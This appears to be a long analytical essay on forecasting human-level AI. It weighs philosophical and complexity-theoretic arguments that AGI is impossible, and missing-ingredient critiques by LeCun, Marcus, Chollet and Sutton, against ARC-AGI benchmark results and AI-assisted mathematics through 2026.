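Skeptics have incentives too. When Ng made his joke, he worked for a company that was building AI products and had little to gain from public fear of them. Marx publishes a newsletter with a section called "Don't buy the AI hype", whose readers would be disappointed to learn that the hype was justified. Academics risk their reputations by taking up a subject that colleagues find ridiculous. These incentives don't show who is right, and neither does Matthews's choice of employer.

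Yudkowsky got past some of this by asking for specific predictions. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one of which was a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. A skeptic could equally ask forecasters to name the most impressive thing they are very confident AI will do within two years.

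## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible or out of reach

Philosophers and mathematicians have offered several arguments that seem to rule out human-level AI, no matter how fast computing power grows. If one of these arguments worked, it would settle the question without any need to study chip sales or the motives of forecasters.

### Turing's nine objections

In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes, which was too optimistic. He also answered nine objections to the idea that machines can think.

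| Objection | Turing's reply |
|---|---|
| Thinking belongs to the soul, which God gave to people but not to machines | This limits God's power, since God could give a machine a soul |
| Thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible | People who feel this need consolation, not a refutation |
| Mathematical theorems show that every computer has questions it can't answer | Nobody has shown that people are free of such limits |
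| A machine would not feel or mean what it wrote | By that standard, nobody can know that another person thinks |
| A machine could never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream | People are generalizing from the few simple machines they have seen |
| A machine can do only what we know how to order it to do (Ada Lovelace, 1843) | Machines often surprised him, and a machine might learn |
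| Nerves do not work in discrete steps, as digital computers do | A digital computer could imitate them closely enough to pass the test |
| No set of rules covers what people do in every situation | Behavior can follow laws even when nobody consults a rule |
| People may have telepathy | Put the contestants in a "telepathy-proof room" |

Turing took the objection from telepathy seriously because he thought the evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. Four of the other objections returned later in more developed forms. Hubert Dreyfus built on the objection about rules, John Lucas and Roger Penrose on the mathematical one, and John Searle on the one about meaning. Something like Lovelace's objection returned in November 2026.

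### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

AI researchers in the 1960s mostly tried to write down what an intelligent person knows as explicit symbols and rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized this approach in "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and later in his book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that skilled drivers and chess players see what a situation calls for because of long experience and a vast background of unstated knowledge, rather than by working through rules.

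Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. A driver should stop at a red light, but not if a police officer is waving her through or an ambulance is stuck behind her. A programmer could add a rule for each exception, but those rules have exceptions too, and the program still has to determine which rules matter at the moment. People do this without effort, but Dreyfus thought a program couldn't do it by following a list of rules.

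*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 paper "astoundingly prescient". Dreyfus saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, that people rely on context, and that they recognize objects largely through unconscious processes. He also noticed that AI research tended to go from early success to lofty claims to disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He had no background in AI, so researchers in the field had reasonable grounds to ignore him.

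But Dreyfus underestimated digital computers. He wrote that they might be near the limit of what they could do, and that researchers could do nothing that led directly to intelligent machines. In the long run, he said, researchers would have to think about non-digital machines. Armstrong and colleagues point out that by 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus later said he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues think his 1965 paper strongly suggests that he had.

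Machine learning avoids the problem of endless exceptions because nobody has to write the rules. A neural network trained on enough examples can recognize a face even though its code contains no rule about faces. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Turing had already distinguished rules that people consult, such as stopping at red lights, from laws that describe how their bodies work. A driver's neurons follow the laws of physics whether or not she can explain what she knows about driving.

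Dreyfus's argument is therefore strong against one way of programming computers but weak against computers in general. A follower of his could reply that a trained network still lacks the body and experience that make human skill so flexible. That may be true, but it is a claim about particular systems, which people can test by observing what those systems do.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

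The mathematical objection relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer could check. The philosopher John Lucas used it against thinking machines in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books from 1989 on. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a computer could prove everything a human mathematician can. The statements it can prove are then the theorems of some formal system, F.
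2. If F includes basic arithmetic, we can construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
3. Suppose F is consistent, meaning that it never proves two statements that contradict each other. If F proved G, then F could also confirm that this proof exists, which contradicts G. So F cannot prove G. Since that is exactly what G states, G is true.
4. A mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true.
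5. She therefore knows something that the computer cannot prove, which contradicts the first step. The same argument works for any other computer.

The trouble is in step 4. The mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To know that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all her mathematical reasoning, so she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If she is such a system, she can't prove her own consistency either. If she assumes it, a programmer could build the same assumption into a computer.

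Mathematicians have been wrong before about whether their own reasoning was consistent. Gottlob Frege spent decades deriving arithmetic from what he took to be self-evident logical laws, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) describes people's uncertainty about their own reasoning as a core objection to Lucas and Penrose, and traces the criticism back to Turing. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and nobody concludes from this that he is less intelligent than everyone else.

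Armstrong and colleagues find another hidden assumption, that a real computer program would behave like an ideal reasoner who instantly proves everything that follows from its axioms. Real programs don't, and neither do people, who often hold contradictory beliefs and can still reason. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a machine that guesses, is usually right and sometimes makes mistakes. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

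Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result that avoids the problem in step 4. They call an AI system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". They call it trusted if people assume it is accurate. They show that a system that is both accurate and trusted can't solve every problem that people can.

The proof uses a program, D, which takes as input another program and a record of the AI's reasoning about it. If the record is genuine and concludes that the other program always finishes running, D runs that program on the same input and returns a different answer. Otherwise D stops. Anyone who trusts the AI can see that D always finishes, because D only runs programs that the AI has correctly concluded always finish. But the AI can never conclude this about D. If it did, someone could give D its own code and the record of that reasoning as input, and D would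 have to return a different answer from its own.

This limit is real, but it doesn't prevent human-level AI in the usual sense. The argument disqualifies a system for failing one contrived problem, which people solve only by assuming that the AI is accurate. The limit also doesn't apply to systems that sometimes make false claims, as people do. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's results to language models, accepts that people have the same limit if their reasoning is a formal system.

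Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose thinks human thought may be a computation in some sense, but not one an ordinary computer can perform. If he is right, a different kind of machine might still perform it, so even his conclusion doesn't rule out building a mind.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a computer program that could hold a written conversation in Chinese as well as a person. He then imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with the program's instructions on paper. People pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions, copies out the symbols they specify and passes back excellent answers. He still doesn't understand a word, and nobody else in the room could. Since a computer running the program would do only what he does, Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand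 Chinese either.

Many philosophers reject the Chinese room argument. A common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man inside it doesn't, just as a brain understands English though no single neuron does. Armstrong and colleagues think the argument depends on intuitions that only some people share, such as the idea that the room merely manipulates symbols while people do something more.

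Forecasters don't need to settle whether Searle's Chinese room argument is right. Searle assumes that the program performs as well as a person, and argues that even a computer with all the behavior of a human being would lack true understanding. Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends only on what machines can do, so someone could accept his argument completely and still expect full automation by 2030. Understanding may matter a great deal to whether a machine has moral rights or can mean what it says.

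Armstrong and colleagues derive a prediction from Searle's argument. If only brains and brain-like structures can understand, and imitating understanding is harder without having it, then a team building an AI from brain-like parts should have an advantage over one writing ordinary computer programs. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge the prediction. Since then, nearly all the progress has come from programs running on ordinary digital chips, which counts against it. Neural networks take some inspiration from the brain, but Searle meant his argument to apply to any program, including one that simulates neurons.

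### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody could use machine learning to find a program equal to a person in any realistic amount of time, even if thinking is computation and such a program exists.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data come from a distribution D, which produces pairs consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. A string of up to *n* binary digits describes each situation, so *n* measures how complex situations can get. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, whose behavior is at least slightly human-like:

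probability that A's behavior is human-like ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviors and |B_s| is the number that a person might show in situation *s*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviors and 10 of them are human-like, a program that chose at random would succeed 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too quickly. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, but her chance of finding one can't be negligible.

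Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, meaning roughly that the work required grows explosively with *n*. If each extra digit doubled the work, for example, a computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years for situations of 100 digits, and about a quadrillion times as long for situations of 150 digits.

#### How the proof works

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The input is a set of examples that each pair a string of digits with a 0 or a 1. The task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts the 0s and 1s perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true.

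Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could treat the strings as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviors, run her method many times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If none did, there is no such program. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such learning method exists. (Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on assumptions that computer scientists widely believe but haven't proved.)

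From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that must be wrong in exponentially many situations, and say that if an AI seems very human-like, nobody has tested it critically enough. Because they can attribute any success to weak tests, their conclusion is hard to check by watching what AI does, so their case depends on the proof.

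#### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that van Rooij and colleagues change the meaning of D partway through their argument. They introduce D as the distribution of human behavior. In the proof, however, Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, so D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behavior is one of the distributions that can't be learned.

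Human behavior has a lot of structure. A person playing chess makes moves that follow the rules, and photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method that suits this structure can succeed even if it would fail on most distributions. If people instead chose their actions by applying a cryptographic function designed to produce unpredictable results, no learner could do better than chance.

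Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things computers can already do. If "human behavior" is replaced with "labels for photographs", the same steps would imply that no computer can learn to classify ImageNet, a collection of labeled images, but researchers trained a network to do this in 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behavior mathematically and show that it is hard to learn despite its structure. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict, but people can't do much in their heads. If the data include the steps they write down on paper, learning gets easier. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that AGI is learnable or that the proof can't be repaired.

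His objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, but a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance by 2040 isn't claiming it's inevitable.

An older argument fails in a similar way. In 2009 Bruce Edmonds used a theorem about learning to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. As Armstrong and colleagues note, this doesn't rule out a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human would ever face.

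In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced human minds. If no physical process could do this in a feasible time, our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless one of the standard assumptions about intractable problems is false. This is good evidence against the strongest claims of impossibility. It is weaker evidence about Dr. Ingenia's method of learning from records of human behavior, because evolution didn't use such records and had vastly more computation available, 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's estimate.

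### "Nobody knows how to build it"

Hattiangadi and colleagues make a less sweeping argument for calling forecasts of imminent AGI "baseless." Their main target is a 2026 paper in which Alan Chan and co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predict that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that superhuman AI will soon follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues object that Chan and co-authors never specify how the research has to progress. AI depends on advances in hardware, data, model design and training environments, and any of these could hold it back. Progress might even require new discoveries in cognitive science.

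Hattiangadi and colleagues then argue that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI, because anyone who could would already have built it. Chan and his co-authors expect AI systems to work out how to build it themselves. But if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, Hattiangadi and colleagues ask, why would the machines they build know? They conclude that any rational estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe should be minuscule.

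The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said in a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm that nobody can specify "exactly what operations these machines need to carry out" to be smarter than us. She concluded that there is no rational basis for concern that such machines will be built.

Häggström (2026), a mathematician who also works at the institute, answered the video in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. He points out that her argument uses only one fact about superhuman AI, that it doesn't exist yet. The same reasoning would dismiss every future invention. It would also prevent economists from forecasting growth, because growth depends mainly on technologies that nobody has developed yet.

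Häggström's best example is nuclear energy. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, though nobody yet knew in detail how to build them. By Hattiangadi's standard, Häggström says, Rutherford was justified and the warning had no rational basis. Häggström agrees that inventions are hard to predict, since anyone who knows exactly how one works has nearly invented it. He thinks this is a reason to be humble about future inventions, not to ignore them.

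Hattiangadi could answer that physicists in 1939 at least had a mechanism. They had recently discovered that uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which could split more atoms. Asking for a mechanism would be fairer than asking for a list of operations. But Chan and his co-authors do propose a mechanism, AI that does AI research. Judging whether it would work requires evidence about how much that research has sped up and what might slow it down.

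Developers have built today's AI systems without needing to know the operations those systems carry out. They can't list the steps by which a language model translates a sentence, because the model learned those steps in training. Turing expected this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. People can also build machines that surpass them. None of the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could have beaten him.

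The point about bottlenecks is the strongest part of the article. It is a good reason to distrust anyone nearly sure that AGI will arrive by 2030. But a forecaster who had given AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, and now sees a 50% chance that some bottleneck she had overlooked will prevent it, should lower her estimate to 25%. To lower it to a minuscule chance, she would have to be almost certain that such a bottleneck exists, and Hattiangadi and colleagues argue only that one could exist.

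## Arguments that current methods lack something essential

Hattiangadi and colleagues argued only that some bottleneck could hold AI back, but other critics name a specific one. They agree that people can build AGI, but they think today's models lack something necessary that more computing power won't supply. Yann LeCun thinks the missing part is a model of the physical world. Gary Marcus thinks it is reliable reasoning with symbols, François Chollet thinks it is efficient learning of new skills, and Richard Sutton and Dwarkesh Patel think it is learning from experience after training.

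If any of these arguments is right, the date of AGI depends on how soon someone has the right idea. But current methods may lack fewer things than the number of critics suggests. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a catalogue of these arguments, points out that some of the problems may be special cases of others.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

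The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a survey for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them mainly in academia and about a fifth students.

The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which of the survey's themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% those in another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a third of the 475 answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 120 people.

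The question also didn't define "current approaches". TechSpot took the phrase to mean adding computing power and data to current models. But in early 2025 "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were only months old, and respondents might have disagreed about whether they counted as a current approach.

Most importantly, the question didn't mention a date. Suppose a respondent gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI within ten years. She also thinks that if scaling won't work, there is a 10% chance each year that someone finds the missing idea and AGI soon follows. She would answer "unlikely", but her chance of AGI within ten years is

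0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9^10) = 72%

So we can't infer much about timelines from the survey unless we know how hard the missing idea is to find. *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017) argued that strong AI within a century would take a conceptual breakthrough, not just bigger and slightly modified versions of existing systems. Its examples of major breakthroughs were neural networks (1957) and backpropagation, the standard method for training them (1974). It classed new network designs as minor advances. Four months later, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It would probably have counted as minor too, yet it turned out to matter enormously. A field may wait decades for a major breakthrough, but minor advances come more often.

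### Models of the physical world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models". A world model predicts what will happen next, and what would happen if the system acted differently, so the system can plan by comparing predicted outcomes.

LeCun thinks text is a poor source for learning this. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10^14 bytes through her eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Nearly all of that visual data shows the physical world.

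He has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate. If each word has a probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is one in 10,000, a 1,000-word answer is right 90% of the time, but a 100,000-word answer is right only about once in 22,000 attempts. This implies that models should almost never finish long tasks, yet they now finish many that would take a skilled person more than a day. The most likely explanation is that models notice and correct many of their mistakes, a possibility the formula excludes.

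In January 2022 he predicted that no model trained on text, not even "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes down anything so obvious. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

Robots are a better test of LeCun's view, though, because describing a push is easier than giving one. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. With that success rate on each task, the robot would finish a household chore made up of five such tasks about 8% of the time. Models built for robots do better at narrow jobs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid picked and packed car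 parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift would fail with about 20 of them.

These results are far below what a person can do, but 61% is surprisingly high for models that supposedly have no knowledge of the physical world. In its 2025 chapter on robots, the AAAI panel argued that a system can't learn how to act just by reading or watching video, but saw no "intrinsic obstacles" to robots that match people.

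### Reasoning with symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticized neural networks. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) and the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that they handle cases similar to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. One network labeled an apple an iPod because someone had stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. Another mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplow.

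A traditional program that adds numbers column by column works on numbers of any length, because its rule applies to every digit. A network that has learned addition from examples may get short sums right and long ones wrong. Marcus therefore wants systems that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. In 2025, 61.8% of the researchers who answered AAAI's survey questions on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic.

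Deep learning kept improving after 2022, but Marcus has a claim to have been right about hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. Leading systems now routinely write programs, run them and read the results. In July 2025 he said this had vindicated him. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, reports a small experiment that also supports him. They built a puzzle solver with no neural network, which scored 13.33% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the test's 2025 competition with 24%, the pair scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

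But symbols don't have to come from a separate program. The OpenAI model that disproved the geometry conjecture about unit distances used no mathematical software. When GPT-6 Astra had to keep notes on unfamiliar games, it invented an algebraic shorthand, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded two steps of a plan. If a network can invent a notation and reason with it, Marcus may be right that intelligence needs symbols but wrong that networks lack them. And if the missing ingredient is the ability to run a program, developers have already added it, so the need for it is no reason to expect a delay.

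### Learning new skills quickly

Chollet makes the most measurable of these arguments. He thinks people confuse skill with intelligence. A system can acquire almost any skill with enough practice, so he argues for judging it by how little experience it needs to learn something new. In the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he gives the example of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about prizes behind doors. Language models tended to give the standard answer even when someone had changed the puzzle so that the answer no longer applied. Developers then patched the failures one at a time. He says more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing such failures and writing better answers.

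In 2019 he published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed to make this kind of preparation useless. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule.

For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger and better-trained model, scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%. He called this a genuine breakthrough, because o3 could adapt to a new puzzle while working on it. In the summer of 2025 he said that his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five.

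Chollet seems to have been right that bigger models of the old kind would not pass his test. But the new idea, reasoning models, arrived within a few years and made computing power more useful, since these models improve with more computation for training and for answering.

#### Three versions of the test

| Test | What the solver has to do | Released | Scores at first | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
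| ARC-AGI-1 | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | Effectively solved by late 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | March 2025 | Under 5% | 24% in November 2025; 91.25% in December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Play a game without instructions | March 2026 | 0.51% | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the setup |

The first test lasted about six years, the second less than two and the third about six months. The 2026 figures for ARC-AGI-2 come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that four teams passed 85% in the annual competition run by Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize. Entrants must use limited hardware without internet access, so the scores don't come from the largest commercial models.

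ARC-AGI-3 was designed to be much harder. It puts a system in a simple video game without explaining the controls, the rules or the goal. The system has to experiment to learn what its actions do, guess what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. The best verified score in July was 7.78%, by GPT-5.6.

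Some of the models' trouble with ARC-AGI-3 came from how they were run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) showed that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the models unchanged but had them write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. Scores on the public games rose to 95–99%, partly because the researchers reran low-scoring games with a second model or setting and kept the better score.

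GPT-6 Astra then nearly solved the hidden games. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. With those features and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to win, and acknowledged that it was wrong.

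By that measure, Astra learns a new game faster than a typical member of the public. But the measure doesn't count Astra's earlier training on a large share of the world's text, which a person doesn't need to learn a video game. Astra's near-perfect run also cost about $19,000, far more per game than the roughly $13 ARC Prize paid its human players.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde argues that the tests are still unsolved as a problem of learning from little data, if we exclude language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles. He trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and it scored 44% on the first test and 7% on the second. This gap is shrinking too, as Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the second test's public leaderboard.

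### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions. Language models, he argued, learn what a person would say in a situation rather than what will happen. They also stop learning when training ends, while animals learn all their lives.

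Patel, the podcast's host, had made a more practical version of this argument that June. He found that language models often did a task fairly well on the first attempt but never improved, however much feedback he gave them. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving a student one try, sending her away, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. No set of instructions would be good enough. He thought this inability to improve was why companies weren't replacing more office workers.

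Patel thinks current methods lack something essential, but his timeline for AGI is fairly short. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and that by 2032 it would learn any office work on the job as easily as a person does.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a brief form of this kind of learning, because a player has to use what it learned on one level to win the next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code, and reread them later. They learned from experience while the network's parameters stayed the same, which makes it harder to argue that a model has to change its parameters to learn.

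Models are still uneven at deciding what to remember. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with OpenAI's memory features but 70.3% under ARC Prize's standard conditions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon falls from 97.5% to 49.8% under those conditions. OpenAI's gap has narrowed from 37 points in September to 30 now, but ARC Prize's games are short and their rules never change. An AI that had done an accountant's job for six months would need notes on hundreds of clients, including some who had given contradictory information.

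There is little evidence about longer, messier work, which METR's time horizons leave out. Paktechstan, the technology site that published Faisal's article, has reported that AI agents ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that all 15 businesses lost money. This fits Patel's argument, but many businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days. A better experiment would run for months and measure whether the agents' results improved.

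### Whether AI can have new ideas

In late 2025 skeptics could still ask why language models had written trillions of words without producing a single correct new idea. They argued that models had been trained on nearly everything people had written, so if they could think, they should have found something people had missed. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having real insights. By October 2026, he reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

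The largest results came that autumn:

| Result | Date | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | September | About 10,000 OpenAI agents found a proof in 88 hours that the equations can produce infinite speeds | Possibly supplied the method; the two sides dispute this |
| Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force | November | Heavily assisted the proof | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge led the work |
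| Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | November | Claude worked on the proof | Alpöge worked with it |
| Linear programming, the standard method for allocating limited resources | November | Found an algorithm whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the inputs have | Posed the problem |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes | November | Disproved it | Posed the problem |

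The credit for the first result matters most to this argument. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that Buckmaster, a mathematician, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If OpenAI is right, the agents both found and carried out a very difficult plan, but if Buckmaster is right, the plan's main idea came from people.

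The optimization results don't depend on that dispute. On the same day, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the mathematician Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in the field. The linear programming result is especially hard to dismiss as checking possibilities until one works, because the solver had to find an algorithm without knowing what it would look like, whereas a conjecture is either true or false.

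Other results look more like the product of persistence. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches for unusual equations called elliptic curves of high rank broke the previous record with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

A skeptic can argue that all of these proofs combine existing ideas, and that may be true, but most human proofs do too, and thousands of mathematicians knew these ideas without finding the combinations. If recombining existing ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, then being limited to recombining ideas is no longer a reason to expect modest results from AI.

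A better argument concerns where the problems come from. Herbert Roitblat coined the term "anthropogenic debt" for everything that AI depends on people for. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, holds that people solve most of a problem when they structure it, choose the model's design and collect its data, which leaves the model only simple computations. People did choose and precisely state every problem in the table, and they built Lean, a program that checks proofs. But "simple computations" is a poor description of the work left to the models. ARC-AGI-3 is also evidence against Roitblat's argument, because players have to discover the goal themselves.

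ARC Prize now accepts that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. According to Faisal, it is designing ARC-AGI-4 to measure the "invention gap", meaning the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. In mathematics, this would mean proposing a concept or question that mathematicians then found worth years of their time.

### Moving the goalposts

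Critics of the skeptics see a pattern in which a skeptic names something AI can't do, AI does it, and the skeptic names something else. Chollet's foundation, for example, is preparing its fourth test in eight years.

The skeptics answer that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. This happened with chess, so it was reasonable to look for a different test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* makes the same argument about ARC-AGI-1, which it says AI labs beat through heavy optimization. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also describes a new form of contamination, in which models have absorbed so much material about the tests that new puzzles of the same type are familiar to them, and they do better on these puzzles even though they haven't seen the answers.

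Both sides can be right, because passing a test is evidence but not proof. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can really learn new skills. She expects a model with that ability to pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a model without it to pass 30% of the time, through optimization or luck. If the model passes, she should raise her estimate to 43%. She can then design a harder test. She moves the goalposts only if she stays at 20%, or decides after seeing the result that the test never meant anything.

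ARC Prize handled this fairly well. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It made a prediction that could fail, and when the prediction did fail, it called Astra a "step-function change". Chollet also changed his forecast. LeCun's example of the table and Marcus's dismissal of AI solving a great mathematical problem as "pure fantasy" were predictions too, and people who trusted those predictions should now trust the theories behind them less.

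Optimists can adjust tests in their own favor. OpenAI asked for different conditions after its model scored badly on ARC Prize's test. It had a good argument, since customers use models with memory switched on, but ARC Prize's standard conditions let it compare companies' models on equal terms. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

### Predictions that can still fail

Some versions of the missing-ingredient view still predict something that other people don't expect.

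| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| LeCun: language models can't be the core of a system that understands the physical world | A robot that a language model controls does ordinary housework as reliably as a person |
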